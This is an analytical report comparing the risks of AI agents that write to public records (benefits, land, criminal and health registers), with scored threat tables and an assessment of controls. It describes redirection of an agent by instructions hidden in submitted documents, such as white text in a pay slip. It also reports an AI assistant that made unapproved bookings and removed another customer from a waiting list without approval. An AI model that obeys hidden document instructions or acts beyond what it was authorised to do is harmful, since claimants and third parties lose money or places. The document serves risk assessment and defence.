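The first two rows split the 25 wrong writes a day from the earlier example. Checks catch fewer wrong-person writes because the value is usually genuine. Each one damages two files, since the namesake's file gets the new value and the claimant's file keeps the old one.

The table assumes 100 attackers, a number partly based on fraud figures from HM Land Registry, which records who owns property in England and Wales. According to HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025), it received 4,429,092 applications to create or update entries in 2024-25 and identified 86 as fraudulent. At that rate, the agency's 1.8 million writes a year would include about 35 frauds. The table uses a higher number because some frauds go undetected, and hiding text in a pay slip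 takes less effort than stealing a house. The success rate is what Gray Swan's tests suggest for a weaker model when each attacker can try 15 times.

The table's assumptions for the mass decision are that a faulty rule runs for two years and the agency takes another year to put things right, so the first households are affected for three years and the last for one. For the deletion, the assumption is that there is a backup the agent cannot reach.

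Losing the audit trail slows the correction of other errors, because staff can't find the document behind a change, but it doesn't make any payment wrong. Its score is therefore 5 per cent of the combined scores for field errors, wrong-person writes and redirection.

### Why a single total hides the worst cases

The six scores add up to 2,255, and the two rare events contribute only about a quarter of this. The agency has about a 93 per cent chance of going ten years without either. But if a mass decision happens, it will do as much harm as about 230 years of field errors.

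A total can also make a dangerous change look like an improvement. Suppose the supplier offers an update that halves field errors but doubles the chance that the agent applies a misread rule to everyone. The total would fall from 2,255 to about 2,200.

The averages also hold only if correction times stay the same during a disaster. The agency's staff normally correct about ten records a day, so 20,000 would take them more than five years at that pace. They could work faster if one rule identified every affected case, as income averaging did in Robodebt. If each case needs its own evidence, the backlog will also delay the correction of new errors.

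It is therefore better to list rare events separately and limit the damage each may cause, for instance that no single fault may leave more than 1,000 households without money. The agency can then check whether its controls would keep the damage below that limit, even if it can't estimate how likely the event is.

### What would change the order

Field errors lose first place if any one of these inputs passes the value in the last column:

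| Input | Starting value | Field errors lose first place above |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a serious harm | 5 | 7.2 |
| Wrong writes that go to the wrong person | 1 in 25 | About 1.4 in 25 |
| Yearly chance of a mass decision | 0.2% | 0.43% |
| Time to restore deleted files | 14 days | 63 days |
| People who send attacks each year | 100 | 720 |
| Writes without a usable audit trail | 5% | About 55% |

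The agency can measure some of these by sampling its writes to find out how often they change the wrong person's record, and by practising restoring a backup to see how long it takes. The Home Office needed more than four months to restore the records deleted from the Police National Computer. If the agency took that long, bulk deletion would easily rank first.

The number of attackers could pass 720 if somebody posted a working attack online. With a model that only 1 per cent of attackers can redirect within 15 attempts, redirection would rank first only if there were more than 17,000 attackers. So the choice of model could matter more than any forecast of how many people will try.

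The weight is a value judgement. At a weight of 20, wrong-person writes score 2,400, mass decisions score 1,600, and field errors fall to third place. The agency can at least choose the weight openly, by publishing it and asking claimants' organisations whether they agree.

The chance of a mass decision matters most, because it is very uncertain and the agency cannot measure it. Michigan's fraud findings and Robodebt are two known cases. If 200 comparable agencies had each run such software for ten years, two cases would imply a 0.1 per cent chance per agency each year. If only 20 had, the chance would be 1 per cent. The score would be 200 at the lower rate and 2,000 at the higher one, which would put mass decisions well ahead of everything else. Language-model agents may also differ from the older software, because a manager can change an agent's instructions in a minute without consulting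 a lawyer, which makes a faulty rule more likely.

If the agency halved the time to correction for every threat, every score would halve and the order would stay the same. Faster correction is therefore worthwhile even if the agency's staff can't agree on a ranking.

### How controls reorder the list

The agency could add three controls: human approval for risky writes, caps on what the agent can change, and staged commitment, in which a change stays provisional until a later step confirms it. The table shows their illustrative effects. The audit trail's score stays between about 50 and 80.

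| Threat | No added controls | Approval | Caps | Staged commitment | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent field error | 864 | 864 | 864 | 864 | 864 |
| Wrong-person write | 600 | 300 | 600 | 300 | 150 |
| Defective mass decision | 400 | 400 | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| Bulk deletion | 192 | 192 | Under 1 | 192 | Under 1 |
| Redirection by a document | 120 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 15 |

Officials spend ten minutes deciding whether to approve each of the 200 riskiest writes a day, such as new bank accounts and stopped payments, which takes about five staff. If they catch half of the remaining wrong-person writes, those errors rank below mass decisions. Quick approval of all 5,000 writes, at the 13.6 per cent catch rate from the coding test, would lower wrong-person writes only to 518 and leave the ranking unchanged. Neither kind of approval would do much to prevent a mass decision, because the officials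 would be applying the same faulty rule.

The caps stop the agent once it has changed 300 files in an hour and block large increases to an award. They almost eliminate bulk deletion if the agent has no other route to the database. They don't stop a mass decision made through ordinary casework, because 20,000 households over two years is only about 27 a day.

Under staged commitment, the agency tries every new instruction or model version on 200 cases, and a lawyer and a caseworker check the results before it applies to anyone else. If they catch four out of five faulty rules, the score for mass decisions falls from 400 to 80. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance similarly recommends increasing a whole agent's access and autonomy in phases, as evaluations support it.

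The agency also holds risky individual changes for five days and notifies the claimant at her old and new addresses. If it held every change, 25,000 updates would be waiting at any time, nearly all of them correct. Those delays would probably do more harm than the errors they prevented. Holding only the 200 riskiest changes a day leaves 1,000 waiting, and because payments are monthly, about one in six of those would miss a payment run.

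The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of the Australian government's AI standard, calls for kill switches, rollback and ways to restore the last known safe state. These measures can limit the damage only once somebody has noticed the problem, so they help more with a deletion than with a misread rent figure.

With all three controls in place, field errors make up about three-quarters of the remaining score, up from 38 per cent. To reduce them, the agency has to compare entries with independent sources and correct errors sooner. If it corrected errors in 30 days instead of 90, the score for field errors would fall to 288.

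### Land, criminal and health records

The same threats rank differently in other registers, because the costs of a false entry, a missing entry and a delay differ.

| Record | False entry | Missing entry | Delay | Likely first threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land register | An owner can lose a house | A buyer may not learn of a mortgage | Costly, but usually bearable for a few days | Fraud through submitted documents |
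| Criminal record | An innocent person can lose a job or spend a night in a cell | A school may hire someone dangerous | Worst when a cancelled warrant stays active | Wrong-person write |
| Health record | A patient may get the wrong drug | A doctor may not learn of an allergy | Can be dangerous within minutes | Silent omission |

**Land.** HM Land Registry already automates some of its updates, though its descriptions don't indicate that it uses an AI agent to do so. Mortgage Solutions' *Register changes hit 4.6 million as digital applications reach 98%* (2026) reports that the registry has extended automation to more simple applications, including some that change how joint owners hold a property. HM Land Registry's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) describes an AI tool that extracts planning conditions and similar restrictions from councils' old records. In the London borough of Newham, the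 work took four people four weeks, compared with an estimated 20 people and three months without AI. All the tool's output passed quality checks the first time, though how reassuring that is depends on how thorough the checks were.

A fraudulent change of ownership costs far more than a typical benefits error. In 2024-25, HM Land Registry made four compensation payments for fraud, averaging nearly £100,000 each. If an agent let through 24 per cent of the 86 fraudulent applications identified that year, and each led to a payment of that size, compensation would total about £2.1 million.

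A short delay matters less. There were 433,000 outstanding applications of the types that follow a completed sale or mortgage, and those of the main types were less than nine months old, according to Today's Conveyancer's *'Meaningful progress' in outstanding applications, HMLR annual report reveals*. Holding a transfer for another week while the owner gets a warning would add little to the wait. HM Land Registry already emails owners who sign up for its Property Alert service. In one case, the owners of a £360,000 bungalow received an alert, visited the property and found new locks and a For Sale sign, and HM Land Registry cancelled the transfer.

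Ordinary errors can remain in the land register for a long time. HM Land Registry's *We're making it easier and quicker to report an error* (2026) gives a target of correcting most errors within 20 working days. But the 20 days begin when someone reports the error, and an owner may not look at the register again until she sells. Legal Futures' *Land Registry misses targets on tackling errors and productivity* reports that the frequency and impact of errors in new entries fell by 2 per cent in 2024-25, against a target of 5 per cent. This was the first year HM Land Registry measured them.

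In criminal records, a conviction written to a namesake's file should carry a weight much higher than 5, which puts wrong-person writes first. Bulk deletion probably comes second, because a missing conviction can endanger people who cannot know about it. Staged commitment should work in only one direction. The police could hold a new conviction for a day while someone confirms the person's identity, but they should remove a withdrawn arrest warrant from the record immediately.

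In health records, omissions are especially dangerous when the next doctor assumes the record is complete, as could happen with the unplaced orders in Liu and colleagues' tests. Loss of access ranks higher for a hospital than for a benefits agency, because a hospital can't wait 14 days for a backup. A five-day hold on updates would itself be one of the worst threats. It may also be hard to estimate how long errors last. The inspector general for US veterans' affairs found that the department's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI, according to FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*.

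### How security specialists rank the threats

OWASP has developed a severity score for agents called AIVSS. It starts from CVSS, a standard score from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws, and adds to it according to what the agent can do:

AIVSS = [C + (10 − C) × F/10 × t] × m

C is the CVSS score. F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. t reflects whether attackers already use the flaw and is normally 0.97. m ranges from 1 for weak or no safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

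In one of OWASP's examples, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session and uses them later. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.7 and the agent's factors add up to 8, so the final score is 9.7. In another, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate results. The CVSS score is only 2.1, so most of the final score of 7.1 comes from the agent's factors, but it is still the lowest of the ten examples. The highest scores are 10.0 for taking over an agent that coordinates others, 9.9 for tool misuse, and 9.7 for both access violations and compromised software components.

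These figures are less precise than they look. OWASP says scores within the same severity band should count as equal, and seven of the ten examples are in the "critical" band. It also warns against averaging scores, because going from 5 to 6 doesn't add the same amount of harm as going from 9 to 10. In a December 2025 survey, OWASP's contributors ranked access violations first and goal manipulation near the top, although goal manipulation has the lowest score in the worked examples.

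OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications begins with hijacked goals, tool misuse, and abuse of identity and privileges. Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote that hundreds of experts shaped the list. But OWASP says the list is largely based on the AIVSS categories, so the agreement between the two is not independent evidence. The six cyber-security agencies recommend building threat models from OWASP's work and MITRE's ATLAS, and a public body that follows this advice closely will probably start with attacks too.

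AIVSS has no term for how often a failure happens. One of OWASP's examples, missing logs caused by a development flaw with no attacker involved, scores 8.3. If an assessor entered the same inputs for a misread rent, it would also score 8.3, whether it happened once a year or ten times a day.

The scores also assume weak or no safeguards unless the assessor can show otherwise, and even strong safeguards reduce a score by at most a third. OWASP calls the one-third limit provisional. In the invented agency, a working cap reduces the score for bulk deletion by more than 99 per cent. The security ordering therefore mostly describes agents whose owners haven't yet limited them, but auditors usually examine systems that already have such limits.

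### Why audits find something different

Public audits of automated decisions have mostly found ordinary errors. The veterans' inspector general found defects in nearly all of the automated grants to survivors. An earlier review by the same office, reported by Fox News, found that 27 per cent of 60 high blood pressure claims handled by an automated system were decided wrongly. Neither review concerned an AI agent.

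Part of the difference reflects how often each failure happens. The US Social Security Administration got 0.22 per cent of its 2025 death records wrong, and about 5 per cent of the automated survivors' grants had payment errors. These rates are roughly 100 and 2,600 times the rate of identified fraud in the land register. The three systems are very different, but even if HM Land Registry had missed nine frauds out of ten, the error rate for death records would still be 11 times the fraud rate.

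Security agencies also encounter failures that involve no attacker. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a news report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes early. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and could not undo the removal. A benefits agency that keeps a waiting list for social housing could face the same problem with an applicant's personal agent.

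Attackers have also had little to gain so far, because few public bodies let agents write to their records. Property fraud suggests that criminals prefer the route with the weakest checks. HM Land Registry (2025) describes frauds in which criminals pose as solicitors, estate agents or buyers, often using fake email addresses. Victims reported 143 such cases in 2024-25 and lost £11.7 million, about 29 times what HM Land Registry paid in compensation for register fraud that year. If an agent became easier to deceive than a house buyer, the current fraud rate would be a poor guide to future fraud. A small group can also change the rate a lot. One investigation by HM Land Registry's counter-fraud team linked a group of people and companies to 29 fraudulent applications, equal to a third of the frauds identified in 2024-25.

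Auditors' methods also affect which failures they find. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists fraud among the things the office exists to combat, but the office's review of survivors' grants checked whether 160 sampled decisions were correct. If attacks were as common as identified fraud in the land register, the sample would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including one. The office would need about 154,000 files for a 95 per cent chance, and a reviewer might still overlook white text on a white page. Security testers have the opposite bias, since they set out to make attacks succeed and learn little about how often anyone would try.

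Audits may also understate the harm from defective decisions. The VA Office of Inspector General's monetary impact figure for that review equals its estimate of the payment errors, so it includes nothing for the defective letters.

The audit findings are a better guide than the security lists to where most of the harm will come from at an agency like the invented one. The security lists are more useful for deciding what to build first, because the agency has to set up separate accounts, caps and backups the agent can't reach before launch. It can measure its error rate properly only once the agent is working. It should then keep counting how many people send documents with hidden instructions. If that number rises from 100 a year towards 720, redirection will soon rank first.
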